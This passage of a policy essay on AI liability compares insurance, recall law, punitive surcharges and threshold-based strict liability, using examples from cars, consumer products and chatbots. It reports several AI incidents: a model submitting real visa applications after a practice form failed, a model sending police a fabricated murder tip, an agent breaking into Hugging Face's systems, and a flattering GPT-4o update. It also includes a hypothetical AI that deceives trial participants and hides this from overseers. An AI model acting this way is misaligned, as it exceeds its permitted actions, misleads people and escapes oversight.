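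Some insurance for AI failures is available. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes large insurers testing policies for financial losses from chatbot errors, a kind of harm that suits private insurance because the victims are easy to identify and the losses easy to count. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling such cover through the start-up Armilla.

Developers had much less insurance than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 1.5% of a $20 billion loss.

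### When an insurer makes a company safer

Being insured can also make a company careless, since the insurer pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, make them pay the first part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to comply only superficially or hide information.

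Trout concludes that insurance improves safety most for catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. If a chatbot keeps getting taxes wrong, its users can leave, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. Customers don't leave over a disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as the escape of a computer worm, so the developer doesn't have the same reason to prevent one. Managers are also most likely to misjudge rare disasters.

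Trout therefore wants developers to be required to insure only against catastrophes, rather than against every kind of harm. He would prefer that they do this through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that pays premiums to itself hasn't transferred any risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.

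A jointly owned insurer would have only a handful of customers and could hardly spread a large loss among them, so Trout's proposal seems more convincing as a way to get developers inspected than as a way to get all their victims paid.

### Paying twice for the same injury

Strict liability would make developers buy more insurance, and their customers would pay for much of it. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026), a law professor at New York University, argues that this could leave potential victims worse off. Many scholars favour strict liability because AI systems are so opaque that victims will struggle to prove carelessness. Geistfeld replies that they overlook the insurance victims already have.

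If a chatbot's bad advice puts someone in hospital, their health insurance may pay the bill. Under strict liability, the developer's insurance covers the same injury, and the developer raises its prices to pay the premium. If strict liability makes the chatbot safer and saves the average user $10 a year in injuries, but adds $30 to the yearly price, that user is $20 a year worse off.

The argument is strongest for common injuries to paying users who have good health insurance. A health insurer can sometimes reclaim its costs from whoever caused the injury, which reduces the duplication. Many people have no insurance for lost earnings or a destroyed business. Strangers hurt by an escaped computer worm don't pay the developer's prices, so strict liability compensates them without charging them for it.

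Geistfeld objects to compensation, not to making developers pay. A civil penalty proportional to the harm would give a developer the same reason to be careful without insuring anyone twice, but injured people would receive none of the money unless the state passed it on.

### The state as last insurer

Private insurers won't cover the largest losses, so Trout would have the government insure those losses for a fee that rises with the risk.

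Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and can pay the first $20 billion itself or through private insurance. A fair fee for a government guarantee of the other $180 billion would be $180 million a year. If the developer could remove the danger for $10 million, and the government would then cancel the fee, the developer would have a strong financial reason to do so. If every developer paid the same fee regardless of its precautions, the guarantee would compensate victims without making anyone safer.

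But nobody knows the chance. If officials thought it was one in 10,000, they would charge $18 million, and taxpayers would unknowingly bear 90% of the expected cost. The developer would still buy the $10 million fix. If officials thought the chance was one in 20,000, the fee would be $9 million and the developer wouldn't buy the fix. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to argue for the lower estimate, and officials would have no past disasters to check it against.

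*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks why the public should insure a private technology. Vaccines protect people who never take them, which helps justify public compensation for vaccine injuries. The case is less clear for a chatbot whose benefits go mostly to its owner and users. A national guarantee might also leave out foreigners. If a worm built with an American model shut down hospitals in Indonesia, patients there could be compensated only if the American government was willing to pay them or the developer still had money.

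## Can a penalty bite before anyone is hurt? Evidence from product recalls

Recall law can apply before a product has hurt anyone. A company that learns its heaters could catch fire has to tell a regulator and offer every owner a free remedy, even if none of the heaters has caused a fire yet. Asbestos victims, by contrast, waited decades for compensation, and for many of them the money had nearly run out by then.

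### From report to fine

The United States has one recall law for vehicles and another, the Consumer Product Safety Act, for most household goods, such as toys and treadmills. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces that act.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" when they have information pointing to an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or to a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". The CPSC gives them 24 hours, and they must report even if the product hasn't injured anyone. A company that is unsure whether it must report can investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. After that, the CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found, so the company gains little by not investigating.

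CPSC staff then judge how dangerous the defect is, considering the severity of the risk, the pattern of the defect and the number of products sold. Many reports go no further, and the CPSC generally keeps them confidential, which makes companies less afraid to report. If the hazard is substantial, the company usually agrees to a recall. If it refuses, the CPSC can order one after a hearing. Owners then get a free repair, a replacement or a refund, which may be smaller for an older product.

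The U.S. Code also requires carmakers to fix defects "without charge", and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces this law. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires carmakers to state how many vehicles might have the defect and roughly what percentage do. A carmaker can ask for an exemption if the defect is "inconsequential" for safety.

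Both laws punish a company that stays silent. The fines in the table come from CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) and, for vehicles, from eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, the online edition of federal regulations as of August 2026.

| | Consumer products | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 24 hours after getting the information | 5 working days after finding that a defect affects safety |
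| Maximum fine per violation | $120,000 | $27,874 |
| Maximum for a related series of violations | $17.15 million | $139.4 million |
| Violations needed to reach that maximum | 143 | 5,000 |

Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, so the fine grows with the number of vehicles, up to 5,000. The vehicle deadline starts only when someone decides that the defect affects safety, so a carmaker can gain time by putting off that decision.

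### A charge by reach that depends on severity

The remedy usually costs a company more than the fine. For a serious defect, the cost is roughly:

recall cost = units in use × share of owners who respond × cost of each remedy

A recall works like a charge per person exposed that applies only to serious risks, so a trivial defect incurs no charge. A flat $1,000 per person makes no such distinction. Of the two chatbot failures in the earlier example, a similar law for AI would not cover wrong advice about tax deductions, because it creates no risk of injury, but would clearly cover dangerous drug doses.

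The cost of a recall gives a company a reason to find defects before it sells anything. Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell 2 million heaters, and there is a 10% chance that they have a dangerous fault costing $50 each to repair. If every owner responds, a recall would cost $100 million, so the expected cost is $10 million. A $5 million test that would reliably catch the fault is worth buying, even if the company expects no injury claims.

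In practice, most owners of household products don't respond to recalls, so a recall protects fewer people and costs the company less. In 2017 the CPSC estimated that companies had corrected about 6% of the recalled products in consumers' hands. At that rate, the heater recall would cost only $6 million and its expected cost would fall to $600,000, so the test would no longer be worth buying.

### General Motors and a 57-cent part

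General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with a weak ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Members of Congress later said a better part would have cost 57 cents per car.

GM engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but the company rejected a fix as too expensive. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger ignition switch for new cars without changing the part number, which made the change hard for investigators to spot. GM began recalling the older cars only in February 2014, and the recall grew to about 2.6 million vehicles. GM's victim compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

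In May 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum penalty, for reporting the defect late. Its later payments were much larger.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fine for late reporting, 2014 | $35 million |
| Payments from the victims' fund | $595 million |
| Agreement with federal prosecutors, 2015 | $900 million |
| Settlements with shareholders and other crash victims, 2015 | $575 million |
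| Settlement with the states, 2017 | $120 million |

The fine was less than 2% of the total, but it was the only payment in the table that GM could have owed if nobody had been hurt.

Congress responded in December 2015 by tripling the maximum penalty to $105 million, and NHTSA (2016) wrote the new amounts into its regulations. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to $139.4 million, or about $54 per car for 2.6 million cars.

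The low cap on fines doesn't fully explain GM's decision. Better switches for 2.6 million cars would have cost about $1.5 million. If GM had expected even a 1-in-20 chance of paying a $35 million fine, the switches would have been worth buying. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that its engineers had treated the stalls as a matter of customer convenience and hadn't understood that the airbags would fail. Like BP's executives at Texas City, they seem to have misclassified a dangerous problem, and a larger fine might not have corrected that.

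### When it pays to stay silent

A cap on the fine matters more once the cars are on the road, because a recall then costs far more than 57 cents per car. Suppose a repair costs $100 per car, every owner responds to the recall, and owners scrap 30% of the cars over the next five years. A carmaker that hides the defect for those five years repairs 30% fewer cars but pays the maximum fine.

| Cars sold | Cost of a recall now | Later recall plus $35 million fine | Later recall plus $139 million fine |
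|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $20 million | $49 million | $153 million |
| 2 million | $200 million | $175 million | $279 million |
| 20 million | $2 billion | $1.44 billion | $1.54 billion |

The higher ceiling makes disclosure cheaper than silence for the carmaker with 2 million cars, provided it is likely enough to get caught. But a carmaker with 20 million cars saves money by staying silent even if it is certain to get caught. The table leaves out compensation for people injured during the delay, which would make silence more expensive. Still, a fixed ceiling on the fine is least effective for the companies with the most customers, because their recall costs keep growing after the fine reaches its ceiling.

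Heat and humidity could make airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata explode and spray metal at drivers. The defect led to the recall of about 67 million airbags in the United States, where regulators have confirmed 28 deaths, or about one for every 2.4 million airbags. Takata had given carmakers false test data for years. NHTSA fined it $70 million in 2015, with another $130 million due if it broke the settlement's terms.

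In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $125 million to injured people and $850 million to carmakers, mostly for recall costs. It filed for bankruptcy that June. Recall costs helped destroy the company, which shows that a charge based on the number of people exposed can be severe even when very few units injure anyone. But the prospect of such a charge also gives a company a strong reason to hide a defect.

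Takata's bankruptcy didn't end the repairs, because American rules make carmakers responsible for safety defects in the parts they install. If AI deployers had the same duty, a bank that built its customer service on a faulty model would have to fix or withdraw that service even if the developer had gone out of business.

### Do fines make companies report sooner?

There is little direct evidence on whether penalties work before anyone is hurt. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) studied recalls that followed NHTSA investigations. They found that carmakers took longer when the problem was more severe, which suggests that delays are longest where they can do the most damage. Investors also punished delay. The study didn't isolate the effect of fines.

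The treadmill maker Johnson Health Tech is a discouraging example. Between March 2018 and October 2022, one of its American subsidiaries received at least 874 reports of treadmills suddenly speeding up, slowing down or stopping, 71 of them involving injuries. Like GM, the subsidiary made new products safer while customers kept using the old ones. It changed its production twice in 2021 but didn't promptly tell the regulator, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

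The company had already been penalized twice for similar failures to report. In 2005 it shared a $500,000 penalty with an importer, as CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Co and Horizon Fitness Inc to Pay $500,000 Penalty* reports. Ten years later it agreed to pay $3 million, six times as much, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty* (2015). It still failed to report the next defect on time. This is only one company, and its fines may have deterred others. But Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, acknowledges that financial penalties alone are sometimes not enough. The settlement also requires the company to appoint a product safety official and send the CPSC sworn compliance reports for three years.

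The latest fine was 98% of the current maximum. Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance*, a law firm's guide, counts at least five late-reporting fines above $15 million since 2023. When fines cluster this close to the maximum, a company that hides a deadly defect may pay little more than one that hides a moderate defect, which is Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence again.

*Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2026) describes a bill, backed by five senators, that would raise the maximum penalty for each violation to $250,000 and remove the limit on the total for a series of violations. In January the cleaning-products company Clorox agreed to pay $14.15 million, less than one day's sales, for failing to report bacteria in some of its products. Under the bill, if the Consumer Product Safety Commission counted each product as a violation,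 a company that hid a defect in 100,000 toasters could face a penalty of $25 billion. Courts would probably reduce such a total, as they have reduced privacy awards.

### Recalls without a repair shop

Some recalls already consist entirely of software updates. In May 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 1,212 cars because their software could steer them into gates and chains. The cars had hit such barriers at least 16 times without injuring anybody. Waymo had installed better software months earlier, so the recall mostly served to put a finished repair on the public record.

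A second Waymo recall, in December 2025, covered 3,067 cars that might drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had again updated the software before the recall, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations. In January 2026 federal accident investigators opened an inquiry. A company can update every car quickly, but a regulator can check whether the update works only if it knows about the fault.

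Both fleets were small enough that a fine per vehicle would have kept growing with fleet size. If Waymo had broken the recall law for all 3,067 cars, it could have owed up to $85 million. For a chatbot, lawmakers would need to base the fine on something other than vehicles.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a recall came in April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. An update to the GPT-4o model, finished on 25 April, made the chatbot flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a physical recall, replacing a $100 part for 500 million people would have cost $50 billion, and most of them would probably never have responded.

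OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had told it before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Nobody knows whether a more expensive rollback would have changed that decision.

A rollback also helps only if the older version is safe. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, died two weeks before the update, so the version OpenAI restored was probably close to the one he had used.

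Developers can't recall a model whose weights they have released. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. In March 2025 Meta said that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, Meta could delete its own copy and warn the public, but it couldn't make anyone else stop using theirs. Recall law therefore gives the developer little to do after release, so precautions beforehand matter more.

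The European Union's AI Act lets regulators order recalls of both AI systems and the models behind them. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, national authorities can order its operator to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, which can mean disabling it. If a system follows the rules but is still dangerous, they can also require the operator to remove the risk. The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that ignores such a demand. Regulators can use these powers before anyone is injured, but no order can erase weights that people have already downloaded.

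### If the fix costs almost nothing

One objection to copying recall law for AI is that the remedy costs too little to deter developers. A carmaker pays for every car it repairs, while a developer can restore an old model for a billion users at about the same cost as for a thousand. If a rollback costs $1 million, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of needing one adds just $1,000 a year to the developer's expected costs, which would not justify spending $10 million a year on preventing dangerous drug advice.

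Because repairs cost so little, the developer saves hardly any money by hiding a fault, so a moderate fine for silence might be enough to make it report. But the developer would still fear bad publicity and lawsuits, and it could repair the model quietly, as GM did with its new switches. Users would be safer from then on, but people injured by the old version might never learn why, and other developers with the same fault wouldn't hear about it.

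Withdrawing a model without a replacement is much more expensive. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Suppose a regulator could keep a chatbot offline until its developer showed it was safe. If that took three months, a developer with 100 million users each paying $20 a year would lose $500 million. One with ten times as many users would lose ten times as much, so the cost would again grow with reach, through lost sales instead of repairs.

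How much this threat leads a developer to spend on prevention depends on when the regulator acts. If the regulator waits until the chatbot's drug advice has injured people, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, the threat adds $500,000 a year to the developer's expected costs. If it also acts on warning signs, such as a model failing tests on drug doses, and these appear in one year out of 20, the threat adds $25 million a year. A $10 million programme that prevents both the warning signs and the disaster is then worth paying for. The threat also works on companies that couldn't pay for the disaster itself, because a developer can more easily afford to lose $500 million than $20 billion.

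A developer could avoid finding warning signs by running fewer tests. The CPSC presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, and applying that presumption to AI developers would reduce the temptation to test less. Withdrawing a chatbot also hurts the people who rely on it, which is a good reason to reserve withdrawal for serious risks.

OpenAI has already accepted a cost of this kind. According to a 2026 letter to Anthropic from the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, OpenAI quarantined the research model behind its own security incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. A delay like that could cost a developer far more than restoring an old chatbot.

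### A false tip to the police

The White House's demand that developers report incidents came after events that hardly hurt anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

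Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes a news agency report that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive.

A charge per user would have missed these incidents, because the models were still in testing. Compensation would have been small, perhaps the cost of some hours of police time. But a model that submits real forms during a test could do serious damage on another website. A duty to report and repair covers near misses like these, even though few people were exposed and nobody was injured.

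On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded both steps of all AI companies, calling notification and repair "not optional". Its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), also requires companies to work with the owners of affected systems to prevent similar incidents. The task force told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public immediately and to help any Americans it had harmed.

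The demand lacks several parts of recall law. The statement doesn't define an incident, so a developer can't tell whether a harmless mistake in testing counts. Unlike the reporting laws in California and New York, it sets no deadline in hours or days and no penalty for failing to report. Public disclosure may also make companies more reluctant to report than the CPSC's confidential system does.

Some of the missing detail may come later. According to Hoefer, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, a few days later to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

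A reporting deadline wouldn't have revealed these incidents much sooner. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, which may have been within the ten working days that the CPSC allows for an investigation. But the first visa application dated from May. In a letter about earlier incidents in Anthropic's test environments, Casar asks whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them.

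## Designs that combine reach, harm and ceilings

Anthropic's stray visa applications and false police tip did so little damage that compensation would have cost the company almost nothing. A developer's worst possible failure, however, could do more damage than the developer can pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, therefore wants courts to make developers pay extra for near misses. Other mixed designs apply strict liability only above a threshold, tie insurance to a model's abilities, set payments by severity, or use reach to decide which developers owe extra duties.

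### A surcharge on near misses

Take a developer worth $5 billion that faces a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of doing $20 billion of damage, like the chatbot that might recommend dangerous drug doses. The expected harm is $20 million a year. But victims could never collect more than $5 billion, so the developer expects to pay only $5 million a year, and the other $15 million goes unpaid. In Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the remedy is to pull this missing liability forward, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse:

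surcharge = unpaid expected harm per year ÷ near misses expected per year

If related near misses happen once in 20 years, the surcharge on each must be $15 million ÷ 0.05, or $300 million, on top of compensation for the harm it did. The developer can pay that. The surcharge gives it reason to spend up to $20 million a year on a fix that prevents both the near misses and the disaster. Without the surcharge, it would have skipped a fix that cost $10 million.

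In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is $2 billion of expected harm, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. Weil reasons that whoever deployed the system probably couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

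The surcharge helps only if preventing the near miss also makes the catastrophe less likely. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* builds this condition into a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when the developer prevents the plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average elasticity for all compensable injuries. If halving the plaintiff's kind of injury also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2, and the plaintiff gets a fifth of what they would get with an EP of 1.

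Dividing by CT stops a developer from lowering its total bill just by making near misses rarer. If near misses came once in 40 years instead of once in 20, while the disaster stayed as likely, the surcharge would double to $600 million. But a developer that eliminated near misses would never pay the surcharge, which Weil admits is a danger. For example, the developer could choose a $1 million filter that stops every near miss but does nothing about the disaster over a $10 million fix that prevents both.

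| What the developer buys | Yearly cost | Fall in expected payments | Net saving | Expected harm left from the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| The filter | $1 million | $15 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| The fix | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million | $0 |

A developer that considers only money buys the filter. The elasticity term should prevent this, because a court that applied it correctly would put no surcharge on injuries that a developer could prevent without reducing the larger risk. The court would then have to attach the $15 million to other near misses, and there might not be any.

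Near misses could also be too rare for the surcharge to work. The surcharge can't exceed what the developer can pay, so in this example near misses must happen at least once every 333 years, or about three times for every disaster. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says current insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. Nobody knows the real ratio of near misses to catastrophes, but the method could reach harms of $10 trillion if it is 1,000 to one, and only $100 billion if it is ten to one.

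Liability also depends on somebody suing. Hugging Face might have had a claim over the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems, but it is hard to see who would sue over visa applications that the State Department never processed. The most informative near misses may be the ones that developers catch in testing, before there is a victim who could bring a claim.

American courts would resist the surcharge too, because they normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The $2 billion clinical trial award is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court's nine-to-one guideline would allow only $90 million. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the constitutional requirement of fair notice, but he told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

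Trout objects that courts' estimates of a catastrophe that didn't happen would vary wildly, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety work. Weil replies that juries' estimates can be rough as long as they aren't biased in one direction. He adds that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict their rules should be, and must make them before seeing how the system fails.

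That reply is weaker when the surcharge is close to the developer's total assets. If near misses come once in 200 years, the right surcharge is $3 billion. A jury equally likely to award nothing or $6 billion awards the right amount on average, but the developer can pay only $5 billion, so it pays an average of $2.5 billion, which is too little.

### Strict liability from the hundredth death

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for states that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable once its models had caused any of the following:

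- the deaths of 100 people
- serious injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over any 12 months. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. All the frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so if a bankrupt start-up had adapted a richer company's model, victims could collect from the richer company. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards.

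The threshold correctly separates the two failures in the earlier example, since wrong tax advice would never cross it and 10,000 drug injuries would. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer worth $5 billion would still skip the fix for the drug failure unless a richer company shared the liability.

A developer can also cross the line through reach alone. Suppose a chatbot gives each user a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of death.

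| Users | Average deaths a year | What a family has to prove besides causation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | Carelessness or a defect |
| 100 million | 10 | Carelessness or a defect |
| 1 billion | 100 | Nothing more, in a year when deaths reach 100 |

Deaths would vary from year to year, so the largest developer would face strict liability in only about half of calendar years.

One argument for the cumulative test is that 100 deaths are 100 times as bad as one, whether or not they happen on the same day. Scattered deaths also attract less attention than a single disaster. There is good reason to put the burden on the company, because it can see the pattern and no family could from its own case. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds the common complaint that developers hold most of the evidence.

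But the family of a single victim has just as little evidence. If 100 developers each had 10 million users, their chatbots would cause about 100 deaths a year in total, and none of the developers would face strict liability. A smaller developer is also no less able to spread the cost. At $10 million per death, roughly the value that US regulators put on a life, the expected harm is $1 per user a year for large and small developers alike.

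The threshold also makes liability depend far too much on a single death. A developer that had taken reasonable care might owe nothing for 99 deaths and $1 billion for 100, which would give it a strong reason to dispute whether its model caused the hundredth. If its models caused 99 deaths every year, it might never face strict liability.

The case against counting scattered deaths this way seems stronger. A true catastrophe would meet the threshold in a single event, so the cumulative test adds little incentive to prevent one. If the reason for strict liability is that care can't remove the danger, the rule should apply from the first death. Applying it that early would bring more lawsuits, and Geistfeld's worry about making users pay twice for insurance would apply to many more injuries. Below the threshold, families could sue under the institute's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI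 Product Liability Act* (2026), but they would have to show that the model was defective.

Illinois legislators considered almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes a bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A careless developer that met these conditions might owe compensation for 99 deaths but nothing for 100.

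### Insurance that rises with dangerous capability

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't convince an insurer to cover the risk, or raise enough money from investors to cover it itself, couldn't release the model. This requirement would apply to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, whose developer would owe little under a charge per user.

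Insurance doesn't replace liability, because an insurer that will never have to pay for a disaster has no reason to inspect the companies it covers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on California's plans for AI policy, warn that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

The amount of cover also matters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring the leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for catastrophes, without the usual exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for chemical and biological harm. If the developer worth $5 billion bought $2 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together pay $7 billion of a $20 billion loss. The $10 million fix would then cut their expected payments by only $7 million a year. The developer would need at least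 $5 billion of cover for the fix to be worth buying.

Developers would struggle to find so much cover. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Even at 6%, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million a year. If the chance of a claim were one in a thousand, the premium would be 60 times the expected loss.

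Many insurers want to take on less AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A strict insurance requirement could therefore keep even a careful developer from releasing anything.

If developers didn't set up the jointly owned insurer that Trout prefers, he would have the government force the insurance industry to provide the cover at a higher price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests issuing catastrophe bonds, which pass part of an insurer's risk to investors, and making the rest of the AI industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't.

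If insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, premiums may still depend on reach. Trout accepts that premiums would depend heavily on facts that are easy to check, such as the size of a company's operations. A premium that rises with the number of users but not with the danger works much like a charge per user. It gives the developer a reason to grow more slowly but no reason to buy the fix.

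American nuclear regulation had a similar flaw. The government based its indemnity fees on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor. Insurers can partly correct this flaw by refusing to cover AI developers that lack particular safeguards. Cyber insurers already require customers to use more than a password to log in.

Linking cover to capability also gives a developer an incentive to run tests that miss what its model can do, because it would then pay less. Someone else should run the tests, or at least check them.

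### Sums graded by severity

Lawmakers could keep a fixed sum per person but set it according to how badly each person was hurt, with a low ceiling for trivial breaches and none for grave ones. In the example of the two failures, the developer might owe less than $10 for each of the 1 million tax losses and more than $1 million for each of the 10,000 drug injuries. If it had enough money to pay, it would then ignore the tax mistake and prevent the injuries, as it should.

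So legislators wouldn't have to value injuries precisely, but they would need a much wider range of sums than existing laws provide. In this example, the largest sum must be more than 100,000 times the smallest. The largest sum is only five times the smallest in Illinois's biometric privacy law, and usually 200 times in copyright law.

Victims would have to prove what caused their injury and how serious it was, but not exactly what it cost them. That would save time in cases like the asbestos suits, where thousands of people had similar diseases. But it would also encourage arguments over the boundaries between grades of injury. If a user has a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot, a court might classify it as distress or as a serious injury. If the payments for those two grades differed by $1 million and 10,000 users had the same complaint, the choice would change the total by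 $10 billion.

A ceiling on total liability for trivial breaches would prevent a clerical mistake from leading to a $17 billion claim like the one White Castle feared. But if a fault took $20 from each of 100 million people, a $10 million ceiling would free the developer from liability for almost all of the $2 billion in harm. A small sum per person would work better. At $5 each, the developer would owe $500 million, and courts would not have to decide when a widespread breach was no longer trivial.

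The ARCH Act contains a rough version of such grading. Besides compensation for victims, it lets a state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no ceiling if the violation disrupts critical infrastructure. Oddly, the penalty would be capped if a model helped someone kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon, but not if it caused a long power cut that killed nobody. The EU's AI Act leaves more to judgement. When authorities set a fine, they weigh the number of people affected and the damage those people suffered.

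Removing the ceiling on liability for grave harm doesn't increase the amount a developer can pay. Graded sums therefore ensure that worse failures cost a developer more only if it has enough money or insurance to pay for the worst of them.

### Reach as a trigger for duties

A large user base can also change a developer's duties instead of how much it has to pay. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them.

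A similar law could require every AI developer with more than 10 million users to test for dangerous failures and monitor its models after release. If this cost each developer $10 million a year, the annual cost per user would be $1 at 10 million users and one cent at a billion.

A fine can enforce the testing programme without ruining the developer. If a regulator had a 50% chance of catching a developer that skipped the programme, a fine above $20 million would make compliance cheaper than skipping it. A developer worth $5 billion could pay that fine, but not for the disaster the tests might prevent. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low unless skipping a year of tests counted as more than 20 violations.

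The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress create duties to test models for emergent capabilities (abilities that appear without anyone having planned them) and to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. The institute would also adjust developers' obligations according to whether anyone could contain and remedy the harm. That should mean heavier duties for a developer that releases a model's weights, since it can't recall them.

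The California and New York disclosure laws reviewed in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) define large companies by revenue instead of number of users. Revenue is a rougher guide to reach, but duplicate accounts can't inflate it.

A threshold based on user numbers misses models that are dangerous before they have many users, as Mythos Preview was. The law would therefore need a second trigger based on what a model can do, and either trigger alone would be enough.

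Weil objects that rules of this sort require regulators to know both how large a risk is and what to do about it, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Regulators need to know less to require testing than to require a particular safeguard, but testing is also less effective, because a developer can run every required test, find nothing and release a dangerous model.

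### The temptation to hide incidents

The five designs need different evidence, and they differ in how much a developer gains by keeping quiet.

| Design | What someone has to prove | Can the developer pay? | Incentive to hide incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
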